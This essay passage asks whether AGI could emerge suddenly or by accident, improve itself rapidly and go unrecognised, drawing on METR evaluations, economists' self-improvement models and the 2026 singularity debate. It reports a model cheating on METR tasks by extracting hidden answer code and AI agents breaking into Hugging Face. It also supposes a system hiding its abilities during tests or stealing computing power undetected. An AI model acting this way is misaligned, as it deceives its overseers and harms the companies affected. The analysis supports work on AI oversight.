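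AGI might also start high, meaning that its first working version would already be very powerful. Some technologies do. The first aeroplane was already 40 feet wide, and half a word processor is not a useful step towards a whole one. AI Impacts judged this unlikely for AGI because it thinks important abilities rarely start high, as people usually have some earlier means of pursuing the same goal. For instance, an AI that suddenly revolutionised the economy would also cause a jump in the ability to turn resources into profit, and such jumps are rare.

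All three verdicts rely partly on the rarity of large jumps in the past. If AGI differs from past technologies in some important way, they could all be wrong for the same reason.

### When the last part multiplies the rest

Much of the dispute comes down to whether an incomplete combination is worth having. Suppose that a system has six parts, each with a quality q between 0 and 1. If each part is useful by itself, the value of the system might be the average:

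V = (q₁ + q₂ + … + q₆) / 6

If the system needs every part, its value is closer to the product:

V = q₁ × q₂ × … × q₆

The table shows what happens when five parts have a quality of 0.9 and the sixth gets better.

| Quality of the sixth part | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.006 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.53 |

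Under the average, the incomplete system already has most of its final value, and the last part adds about a fifth. Under the product, the last part makes an almost worthless system 90 times as valuable.

The product alone doesn't cause a sudden leap, however. If developers improve the sixth part slowly, the system passes through every row of the table. For a leap, the part itself has to improve suddenly, and combining existing algorithms is one way that could happen. A memory system or search method already perfected for another purpose can go from missing to excellent on the day developers connect it.

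This would also explain how five good parts could exist before the whole system was worth anything, since they would have been useful elsewhere. A chimpanzee's perception and memory help it survive, though they can't help it build a reactor. Evolution could keep a part only if it did some good, or at least little harm, when it appeared. But an engineer who copies parts of a finished brain can assemble them in any order, and may add an essential one last.

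Extra spending can smooth out some leaps of this kind. AI Impacts imagines that guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets travel faster than 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so bullet speed might jump but buyers' value for money would not. AI Impacts thinks nuclear weapons may fit this pattern, because they were a huge jump in explosive power for their weight but not obviously in cost-effectiveness. However, manufacturers will spend this much only if they know about the threshold. If nobody realises what the last part would do, nobody will bid up its price, so an accidental leap could be larger than a planned one.

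People can also stand in for a missing part. If a person supplies the sixth ability at a quality of 0.9, the system reaches 0.53 before anyone automates that ability. Christiano similarly expects people to be adding little to a process by the time AI replaces them completely. Yudkowsky objects that neither horses in transport nor human players in Go were replaced this way.

Full automation could still cause a leap in speed. Suppose AI does 90% of a job at 100 times human speed and a person does the rest. The whole job goes about 9 times as fast as with a person alone. If AI does 99%, the job goes about 50 times as fast, and if it does everything, 100 times. Going straight from 90% to 100% makes the work about 11 times as fast in one step, but reaching 99% first splits the increase into two smaller steps.

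AI systems since 2025 don't fit either formula perfectly. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 resemble a product in that better memory alone made a large difference. But more reasoning added 45 percentage points when memory was poor and almost nothing when it was good. The 100% ceiling exaggerates this difference, but reasoning seems to have made up for some of the missing memory, and a missing part matters less when another part can do some of its work.

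The product describes long tasks better, since one uncorrected mistake can ruin the whole task. Progress across many tasks looks more like the average, because different tasks lack different parts, and a new part may suddenly make some tasks possible while having no effect on others. In Alexander's account, the essayist Gwern describes progress as a stack of S-shaped curves. Each invention brings rapid gains that later level off, and the overall trend continues only if somebody finds the next invention. A smooth trend can therefore contain many sudden improvements.

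A sudden leap to superintelligence would require almost all the remaining tasks to depend on the same missing part, with no substitute for it. That part could be the ability to keep learning after training. Byrnes thinks of AGI as a system that can work out what it doesn't know, rather than one that already knows everything. Language models have partial substitutes for this ability, such as notes and saved reasoning, so developers may improve it gradually. But they could also suddenly discover a much better method.

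### Looking for a part and finding more

Yudkowsky expects a leap, but he thinks an explicit AGI project will produce it, not an accident, because AGI is "rather easier" to build on purpose. Byrnes likewise expects researchers to find the brain-like algorithm because they are looking for it. Christiano expects people to see AGI coming and invest heavily.

Under the product formula, developers have a strong reason to look for the missing part. In the example above, raising the weak part's quality by 0.1 adds 90 times as much value as raising one of the strong parts by the same amount. Anyone who can measure the parts separately will know which one to improve.

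The result could still surprise developers if they misjudged the other parts. If they believe the other five each have a quality of only 0.5, they would expect a sixth part of quality 0.9 to bring the system to about 0.03. But if the other five are each really at 0.9, the system reaches about 0.53. The new capability would then be accidental, even though the developers planned the improvement that produced it.

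When GPT-5.6 Sol did badly at ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI had a clue that the other parts were strong, because the model's success in mathematics made weak reasoning an unlikely explanation. A firm that gives its customer-service agents a better memory would probably have no such clue. It would know that the agents had been forgetting what customers told them, but it might not know how capable they would be at everything else once they could remember.

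## Would a system that emerged by accident go on to improve itself rapidly?

Suppose that the customer-service agents, once they had a better memory, turned out to be as capable as human experts at nearly everything. The firm would have an accidental AGI, but AI progress would continue at its old pace until somebody, or the agents themselves, used that ability to build better AI. A takeoff requires the new system to speed up the development of its successors. Progress can only keep accelerating if each successor speeds up the development of the next by enough to offset the growing difficulty of the work.

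### The condition for a runaway

Let "software quality" mean the amount of useful work AI software gets out of a given set of chips. Let r be the number of times software quality doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same, so research effort per month is proportional to software quality.

To double quality, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. But quality has doubled in the meantime, so the research also goes twice as fast. The length of each doubling, compared with the previous one, is therefore:

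2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is above 1, the doublings get shorter. The table assumes that the first takes six months.

| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 19.7 months | 27 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 4.8 months | 2.4 months | 26 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. When r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last. When r is 1.5, each takes about 79% as long as the last, so if the first takes 6 months, the total never exceeds 6 / (1 − 0.794), or about 29 months, however many doublings there are.

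Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow the first ultraintelligent machine. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or something the loop needs runs short. In the simple formula, an explosion follows only if r is above 1.

Even then, the formula describes efficiency rather than intelligence. If the software became a thousand times more efficient, the same chips could run a thousand times as many copies of an AGI. Together, the copies could do far more work, but they would be no more intelligent unless some of them found a way to build a more intelligent system.

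### Chips and waiting times

The formula also treats better software as the only thing research needs, leaving out the computing power researchers use to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe two possibilities. If extra thinking achieves little without extra experiments, the loop will slow to a stop for lack of chips. If careful thinking can replace experiments, for instance by picking out the few worth running, the loop can continue. They used past data to try to find out which is true, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

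Some steps also take a fixed amount of time. If every doubling in the r = 1.5 example also required a two-month training run that nobody could shorten, the first ten doublings would take 46 months instead of 26. Every later doubling would take at least two months, so the software would no longer become infinitely good in a finite time.

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that progress can head towards infinity by a fixed date only if the time for each round of improvement shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If every round takes at least a day, or even a second, this can't happen, however much each round adds. Rewriting a harness takes seconds, developing a better training method takes months, and developing a successor to the most advanced chipmaking machines takes decades. The harness can be rewritten fastest, but it is only a small part of the system.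 Forethought thinks that an agent which keeps redesigning its own harness might improve a little, but would be very unlikely to take off while the underlying model stays the same.

Forethought considers it plausible that progress would speed up while AI shortened the research steps, stay fast but steady once they could get no shorter, and finally level off. That could still be dangerous, because research moving ten times as fast as it does with people alone would bring a decade of progress each year. Forethought also warns that measurements over a short period can't show whether an explosion is under way, because the feedback loop could become stronger or weaker later.

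### How strong was the loop in 2026?

People still do much of AI research, so doubling the quality of the software doesn't double the research effort. Let s be the percentage by which research effort rises when software quality rises by 1%. The simple formula assumed that s was 1. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − s) times as long as the one before, so the loop can sustain an acceleration by itself only if:

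r × s > 1

Cunningham and eight other economists estimated both numbers from published data. Algorithms had been getting about three times as efficient each year, while research staff and computing power for experiments had also been growing roughly threefold, which makes r about 1. To estimate s, they used Epoch's Capabilities Index, which rises about 6.5 points each time software becomes 2.7 times as efficient. The loop would therefore sustain itself if each extra point made research at least 15% more productive.

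They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster, and later Anthropic's staff reported that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% per point. The loop therefore had about 60% of the strength it needed. With staff and chips held constant, each doubling would take about a third longer than the last.

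Much of this estimate depends on how productive Anthropic's employees felt, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The employees were also describing Claude Mythos Preview, while the index score came from a different model. If the true gain was only twofold, the gain per index point would be 4.4%. However, the economists believe the gain per point has been rising. In a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies the abilities and risks of AI systems, two of them called the estimate "very loose" and wrote that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

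Naam thinks the loop is much weaker. He calculates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, while Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply only about 1.7 times. His evidence includes OpenAI's record of its own research tasks. Without human help, OpenAI's models completed 86% of the tasks that would have taken a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, they had an 80% success rate on tasks of about 15 minutes, while benchmark results suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol should achieve that rate on tasks of about four hours. Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ, but he thinks the gap is too wide for this difference to explain fully.

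His evidence is about how much research AI can do alone. An assistant that needs help every 15 minutes may still make a researcher much faster, so a short limit on independent work is compatible with a substantial s. But that limit is strong evidence against rapid self-improvement by a system that has to work without help.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas compared AI progress with research spending and found that progress had sped up, but each further unit of it cost more than the last. They also estimated a model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out. Even in the example with r = 1.5, each doubling takes 59% more effort than the one before, but progress still accelerates because each doubling also makes research twice as fast.

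### METR's report on Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published the most direct evidence so far. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, where they interviewed staff and saw data on training, computing power and models that the company had not released. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

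The main measurement was Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* adds that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, but called this figure uncertain. If it is right, scores would have risen about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's extra contribution.

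This acceleration is hard to see in public results, such as the steady rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that people who look only at Anthropic's released models could argue that there was one step up, at Claude Mythos, and no lasting change in pace. He thinks that argument fails once the unreleased models are included.

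Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR considered most useful. In a reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI was speeding up the company's research, but said it was hard to tell by how much.

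METR also pointed out that the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress in the comparison period may also have been unusually slow. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, reports that some sceptics attribute Anthropic's gains to spending on chips, which has been growing faster than the models' abilities. METR's finding about training computation doesn't fully answer this, because a company can also spend more on experiments and on running AI assistants.

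Whether the loop could sustain itself is a further question. Anthropic's researchers were mostly using AI as an assistant, and METR's comparison did not hold staff and chips constant. In informal polls, employees said that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier. A real doubling of research productivity would meet Cunningham and colleagues' threshold for a self-sustaining loop if the index had risen by less than about five points over those months. But METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, since people answered with little thought and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

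METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and wasn't confident. Its report makes a strengthening loop more plausible than the public data did, but doesn't show that the loop has crossed the threshold.

### The case for an explosion

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, co-wrote GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (September 2026) with Jack Clark of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and others. The paper argues that automation could compress years of AI progress into months or less. Only thousands of people do research on the most advanced AI, but companies could run enough copies of an AI researcher to match millions. Those copies would help build better successors, and the workforce would grow again.

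The size of this workforce is a poor guide to its output unless the work divides well, and Naam found that the benefit of extra agents falls off quickly on hard problems. The authors acknowledge diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate, but say preliminary evidence suggests the loop could overcome both. They cite benchmark trends and Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports about their own automation. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) had reached a similar conclusion about software alone.

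*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a second feedback loop, in which AI raises economic output and some of the extra money pays for more research. In the paper's simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of research in other sectors. The result depends on fully automating software research, which no company had reported doing by late 2026.

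### A sudden leap into a weak loop

All this evidence comes from gradual progress, but an accidental discovery could make software much better suddenly. In the simple formula, such a jump can produce a burst of rapid improvement even if the self-improvement loop is too weak to keep improvement accelerating.

In the example with r = 0.7, the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes longer. Suppose a lucky combination makes the software four times as good without using up any of the ideas that researchers would have found next. Those ideas are as hard to find as before, but research goes four times as fast. The next five doublings then take 1.5, 2.0, 2.7, 3.7 and 4.9 months, so the software gets another 32 times better in about 15 months. The sixth doubling is the first to take longer than the original six months.

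If the leap instead consists of ideas that researchers would have found anyway, it moves them two doublings ahead in the same sequence of ideas, and the next doubling takes 10.9 months. An unexpected combination could be either kind of leap, or something in between.

These figures are still based on the assumption that AI does all the research. With Cunningham and colleagues' estimates of r and s, a fourfold leap makes research only a little over twice as fast, and the growing difficulty of research cancels that speedup after about three doublings.

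Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" for another reason. AI is probably much better at improving some parts of a model's training than others. If two necessary stages use the same computing power and AI reduces one of them to almost nothing, the whole process becomes only about twice as efficient. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

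*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents that do research to robots that pick apples. So far, the agents have been picking the low-hanging fruit, or the easiest improvements. A newly emerged system might make many of these in its first weeks and then slow down, in which case extrapolating from those weeks would wrongly predict an intelligence explosion.

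### Who would supply the chips?

None of this applies unless the system can change itself. The firm with the customer-service agents probably rents its model from a developer. The agents might rewrite their own instructions, improve their tools and memory, and start more agents, all within hours, but Forethought expects this kind of loop to level off. To go further, they would need the model's parameters, its training code and a very large number of chips.

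To improve itself rapidly, a system would also need more chips than one training run requires. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used 10% of the computing power OpenAI devoted to research and development in 2024, and experiments used the other 90%. A system that copied a finished model and trained it once would still lack most of the computing power a company uses to find out what is worth training.

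The firm would therefore have to buy the chips or find a partner that had them. A furniture company, for example, would presumably ask why its customer-service software needed a data centre. The request would reveal the system, or at least lead people to discuss it.

The system might also steal the computing power it needed. The attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents can break into an outside company's computers. But the theft would have to go undetected for as long as the research took, and long training runs give the chips' owners time to notice. An open network of agents might attract less attention by buying computing power in small amounts through many accounts. It would then have to coordinate a long series of experiments among members with different owners, and the tests of agent groups suggest that such groups do this badly.

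Poor judgement could be another obstacle. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes a test in which AI agents had six days, chips and web access to answer the central questions of two unpublished research papers, without seeing the original findings. They read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up their results without help. The original researchers graded the agents' papers 1 and 2 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents had kept pursuing unpromising ideas, and neither spent even half of its budget. Two papers are a tiny sample, and a superhuman system would presumably do better. But a system could excel at many other things and still waste its chips on unpromising ideas.

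If the accident happens inside an AI company, the system may already have nearly everything it needs to improve itself. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, note that research agents have the same access as insiders to a company's most sensitive code, data and models. They also have a budget for experiments. The system wouldn't need a goal of improving itself, because the company has already given it the task of improving AI.

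People at the company would still supply the chips, but as a matter of routine. A manager who gives an agent more computing power because its last ten experiments succeeded knows that the agent is useful, but may not know how capable it is at anything else. According to Sarma and colleagues, no AI system that a company has disclosed sets its own research agenda or designs its successors, so people were still making the largest decisions in the autumn of 2026.

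### When automated research makes the discovery

The research loop could also produce the accident. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system, while trying to raise benchmark scores, might discover a method that lets models learn from very few examples and keep learning after training. Its developers would have asked only for better scores. But the ability to keep learning could plausibly be the last missing part, and a model that had it could take over kinds of research that people still had to do. In the terms used above, the discovery would raise s as well as software quality, so a loop that had been too weak might become strong enough to sustain itself.

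Automated research also eases the main limit on finding useful combinations, which is the effort needed to test them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research suits AI systems because it rewards persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the workforces of leading AI companies, including AI agents, will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. If even a small share of those agents tested combinations of known methods, they could try far more than people ever have.

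The agents would still need a way to recognise a good learning method. If a new method did badly in small experiments and well only in a large model, they would probably drop it early, much as the agents in the two-paper test misjudged which ideas deserved more time. METR found that AI was not yet making highly significant contributions by itself to the most important stages of training, so a person would probably have to review a promising method before it reached a leading model. That person might see it as one successful experiment among hundreds, with a better score and no explanation of why it worked.

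## Why might nobody notice?

The person who reviewed that experiment would have the first chance to notice a superintelligence, but could easily mistake it for a slightly better model. A gap in the tests would be enough to keep the builders from knowing what they had made. Alternatively, the builders might know, but outsiders might not because the company hasn't told them. The whole world could also miss the superintelligence for years and only later try to work out when it arrived, but for that to happen, its effects would have to stay small or look like something else.

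### Tests that run out of hard tasks

If a system passes everything in a test, the test can't show how far its abilities have jumped. METR's time horizon has reached this point. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task that an AI agent has an even chance of completing, measured by the time a human expert needs. METR runs the agent on tasks of many lengths, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve to show how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

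According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), leading models such as OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

The method needs tasks that the agent fails about half the time, and long tasks are scarce. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a set of 228 tasks, only 31 of which take people eight hours or more. If an agent completes most of those, the estimate depends on a few failures and on how far METR extends the curve past its data. A system that could do a month's work and one that could do a decade's might both pass every task and so be indistinguishable on the test.

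GPT-5.6 Sol was also hard to measure because it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated a time horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted these attempts as failures, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. When it excluded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, or from less than two working days to more than five working years.

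METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI abilities. That is sensible when progress is gradual, but the trend can't rule out an accidental leap, which would depart from it. Only the other benchmarks could rule one out, and only if they still had enough hard questions.

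Even below 16 hours, the estimates are rough. METR doesn't know exactly how long its tasks take people, and its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for this could shorten the best models' horizons by about 30%, though the figure could be anywhere from 0% to 60%.

A horizon in one field is also a poor guide to horizons in other fields. In a separate note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reports that horizons were similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where a model must use a computer by looking at the screen. It puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A leap in persuasion or business strategy might not affect performance on the software tasks at all.

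### Abilities that nobody has drawn out

Testers may also fail to bring out an ability that a system has. Elicitation means finding out what a system can do at its best. Before a full evaluation, METR tries a model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a harness and fixes failures caused by the setup rather than the model. It then runs each task six times and afterwards checks whether the model had enough tokens.

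Even the most careful test gives only a lower limit on what a system can do, because a system that fails a task under one set of conditions may succeed under another. Changing the conditions can make an enormous difference, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses show.

An invented example shows why the number of people who try a system matters. Suppose that an ability appears in one out of every 10,000 ways of setting the system up, and that each setup is an independent try. The chance that n setups all miss it is:

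P(miss) = (1 − 1/10,000)^n

If only one in 10,000 randomly chosen setups reveals an ability, a developer that tries 100 has about a 99% chance of missing it. If the public tries 100,000, the chance that everybody misses it is about 0.005%. An ability could therefore stay hidden throughout a company's own tests and appear soon after release.

Many users copy the same few setups, so they test fewer of the possible combinations. Anyone who finds a superintelligent one also has to realise what it can do. Somebody who asks for help with a tax return and gets a perfect answer has no reason to suspect that the same setup could solve problems in physics.

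A system might also conceal its abilities during tests, in which case even careful elicitation could fail.

### Systems that outsiders can't test

Companies use new models internally before they release them, so outsiders often can't try the most capable model in the world. METR publishes time horizons only for public models, and tells readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable ones. It also skips some releases, and its chart still lacked Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 after the May 2026 update.

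Outside testers who get special access may not be free to report everything they learn. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the evaluation. METR says the review did not change its conclusions. But it warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information.

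Sometimes a company chooses to reveal what an internal model can do. On 1 August 2026, according to TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026), OpenAI published ten results on mathematical problems that had been open for at least a decade. An internal version of Astra had produced them, about a month before OpenAI began to release the model. If OpenAI had kept the results to itself, outsiders would probably have thought AI was much less capable that August.

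Yudkowsky argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that a breakthrough comes when the best-informed project is ready, while everyone else estimates its date from their own knowledge. His example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in a squash court at the University of Chicago. While it was running, people outside the project probably still thought nuclear power was fifty years away.

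One reader replied that a lack of evidence for a secret AGI is still weak evidence against one. Its strength depends on how well companies keep secrets. If a secret AGI had a 50% chance of leaking within a year, a year without a leak should halve the odds that one exists. If the chance of a leak were 90%, the odds should fall to a tenth. But this reasoning works only if somebody knows the secret, and employees can't leak it if they have mistaken the AGI for an ordinary model.

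A patchwork AGI might have no insiders. Each owner can test its own agents and read the messages they exchange with others, but it can't inspect the rest of the network. A tester could hire the network as a customer, but would see only how one job went with the agents that took it. Different agents might take the next job, and the network might have changed by then.

### How long a change of pace stays hidden

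People who watch an index of AI abilities can recognise faster progress only after the scores have moved clearly away from the old trend. Suppose that an index has been rising 15 points a year and its pace suddenly doubles to 30. The scores are noisy, so people need to see a gap of 4 points between the index and its old trend before they trust the change. If v is the old pace, m is the number of times faster the new pace is, and g is the gap they need, the wait is:

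t = g / ((m − 1) × v)

With these figures, t is 4/15 of a year, or about 3.2 months. A takeoff that lasted a few weeks would be over by then.

A takeoff of weeks would presumably involve much more than a doubling of pace, so the gap would open sooner. But METR says one evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, because the software breaks, tasks need repairs and people have to check for cheating. The table assumes that results arrive two weeks after the gap opens.

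| New pace | Time until the gap is 4 points | Rise in the index before the results arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the old pace | 97 days | 9 points |
| 10 times | 11 days | 10 points |
| 100 times | 1 day | 62 points |

If progress ran at 100 times the old pace, the invented index would rise more than three times as far as Epoch AI's index did between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra before anyone saw the first unusual result. Beyond a certain speed, the delay comes almost entirely from the time it takes to test a system, and a larger leap gives people no extra time.

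The example is also optimistic, because it assumes that testers always have access to the newest system, while outsiders often wait months for the next release. A single surprising score might come from a new harness or a mistake, so careful people would want a second one. Progress at Anthropic sped up in late 2025, and METR's explanation appeared about a year later.

### Smoke without an alarm

People may still hesitate to act on the evidence. Yudkowsky's essay begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, in which smoke entered a room where students were filling out questionnaires. Five out of eight groups of three did not report it, even when it made them cough. Students reacted 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky thinks people in groups are afraid of looking foolish. A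 fire alarm solves this problem because everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

He argues that nothing will play this role for AGI, because people can always explain away an impressive result. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, he writes, the main lesson was that a machine could play chess surprisingly well without general methods. AlphaGo used more general methods, so he took it more seriously, but anyone could still argue that Go had turned out to be easy too.

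Experts can also be wrong about work they are about to do themselves. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he and his brother achieved it. Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. Yudkowsky picked these cases to make his point, so they don't show how often experts are this wrong.

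A reader of the essay compared the situation to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The average wait is always 20 more rolls, even immediately before the 1 comes up, so a person can have the right estimate and still get no warning. The comparison works only if past AI progress, like past rolls, tells us nothing about what comes next. If AI abilities build on one another in a measurable way, people should be able to see at least some progress towards AGI.

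Katja Grace (2021) makes a similar objection. She expects the evidence to keep changing until AGI arrives, and people's opinions to change with it. She also doubts that fire alarms work as Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, participants sitting with calm actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm also rang.

In Grace's account, people usually respond to a danger slowly, by gathering evidence and talking about it, and a few risk embarrassment by speaking up early. A small group was the first to worry about the ozone layer, and a 1976 report from the US National Academy of Sciences then strongly supported their hypothesis. Several countries banned the chemicals responsible without waiting for everyone to agree. She adds that fire alarms exist because people built them and decided in advance how much smoke should set them off.

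Events since then partly support both Grace and Yudkowsky. Shivam reports in *AI singularity explained* that in July 2026, more than 1,100 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked governments to prepare ways to slow the most advanced AI development. This looks like the gradual spread of concern that Grace describes. Yet people still argued about what each new advance meant, as Yudkowsky had predicted.

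The process Grace describes may also be too slow. Concern about the ozone layer had years to spread, and she admits that the process doesn't look obviously good enough for AI. If a takeoff lasted only weeks, the first researcher to suspect that a superintelligence had emerged might spend most of that time deciding whether to tell anyone.

### The singularity dispute of 2026

In the summer of 2026, people who had watched the same events disagreed about whether the singularity had begun. Elon Musk announced on 22 July that it had. Sam Altman said the same in a podcast three days later, and ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) noted that he spoke days after his company's technology had hacked another company. In May, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had more cautiously placed humanity in the "foothills" of the singularity. Asked whether he thought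 it had arrived, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell answered, "No, and nor does Altman", pointing out that Altman's forecasts put the necessary abilities years away.

Part of the dispute was about the meaning of "singularity". Shivam points out that Altman and some of his peers seemed to use the word differently from the people who introduced it. In a 2025 essay, Altman had described only a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement and distinguished it from an AI system that rewrites its own code without help.

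But two South African experts interviewed by TechCentral disagreed about whether the singularity had started, even though they agreed that the test was whether AI could improve itself. Steven Boykey Sidley, a partner at an investment firm, thought it had, because Claude would design and write its own next version with only a little human oversight. Benjamin Rosman, a professor of computer science, concluded that the singularity had not arrived.

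Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), argue that language models can't make themselves smarter because their parameters are fixed after training. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unchanged by the attack, and people have to start every new round of training. This is a good argument against the idea that a single model was improving itself as it ran, but it is weaker against Sidley's claim about one model helping to build the next.

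They also reject the idea of a single scale of intelligence on which machines could overtake people. AI is already far better than people at some tasks and very bad at others that any child can do, so it's hard to say when AI becomes more intelligent than people. This doesn't rule out superintelligence, since a system could in principle become far better than the best humans in one field after another, until this was true of almost every field.

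Some experts doubt that people could recognise the singularity while it was happening. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that we will be able to identify it only in hindsight, because an exponential curve always looks steep ahead and flat behind. If a quantity doubles every year, next year's gain always equals the current total, so every year can look like the turning point. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares the singularity to falling into a black hole, according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* A person who crosses the event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can escape, may notice no change at that moment. In 2026, Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of self-improvement and thought AI still lacked the ability to keep learning.

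The dispute doesn't show that a real superintelligence could go unrecognised, because there probably wasn't one. If the sceptics were right, Altman and Musk had raised a false alarm. But after hearing several executives announce the singularity too early, people may dismiss the next announcement even if it is correct.

### Would the effects give it away?

A superintelligence that acted on a large scale should be hard to overlook, even if no test had detected it. It could make discoveries, take over markets or break into computer networks faster than any human organisation, and people would see the results. This is the best reason to doubt that superintelligence could stay unrecognised for long.

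One reply is that the system might not use most of its abilities. If people ask it only about late deliveries, it may never produce a scientific discovery. This is plausible for a system with few users and a narrow job, such as the customer-service agents imagined earlier, but much less so for a public model, which people ask about almost everything. The explanation also fails once someone makes full use of the system or it acts on its own.

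A superintelligence might also have few effects at first because it is new. Its owners might spend weeks on tests, or have only enough chips to run a few copies. Legal barriers could slow its spread through the economy, as Yudkowsky expects for other AI systems. But once the owners understood what they had, they would have strong reasons to use it, and legal barriers to trade would not stop it from solving a famous mathematical problem. These delays might hide a superintelligence from the public for months, but probably not for many years.

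People might also see the effects but attribute them to something else. Crowcroft told Live Science that the Hugging Face attack showed poor security and had nothing to do with superintelligence. Riemer and Peter blamed a failure of security governance at OpenAI. They were probably right, but somebody could give the same explanation for an attack by a far more capable system. Hugging Face also disclosed the break-in several days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the cause, so even when an effect is obvious, its cause may not be known right away.

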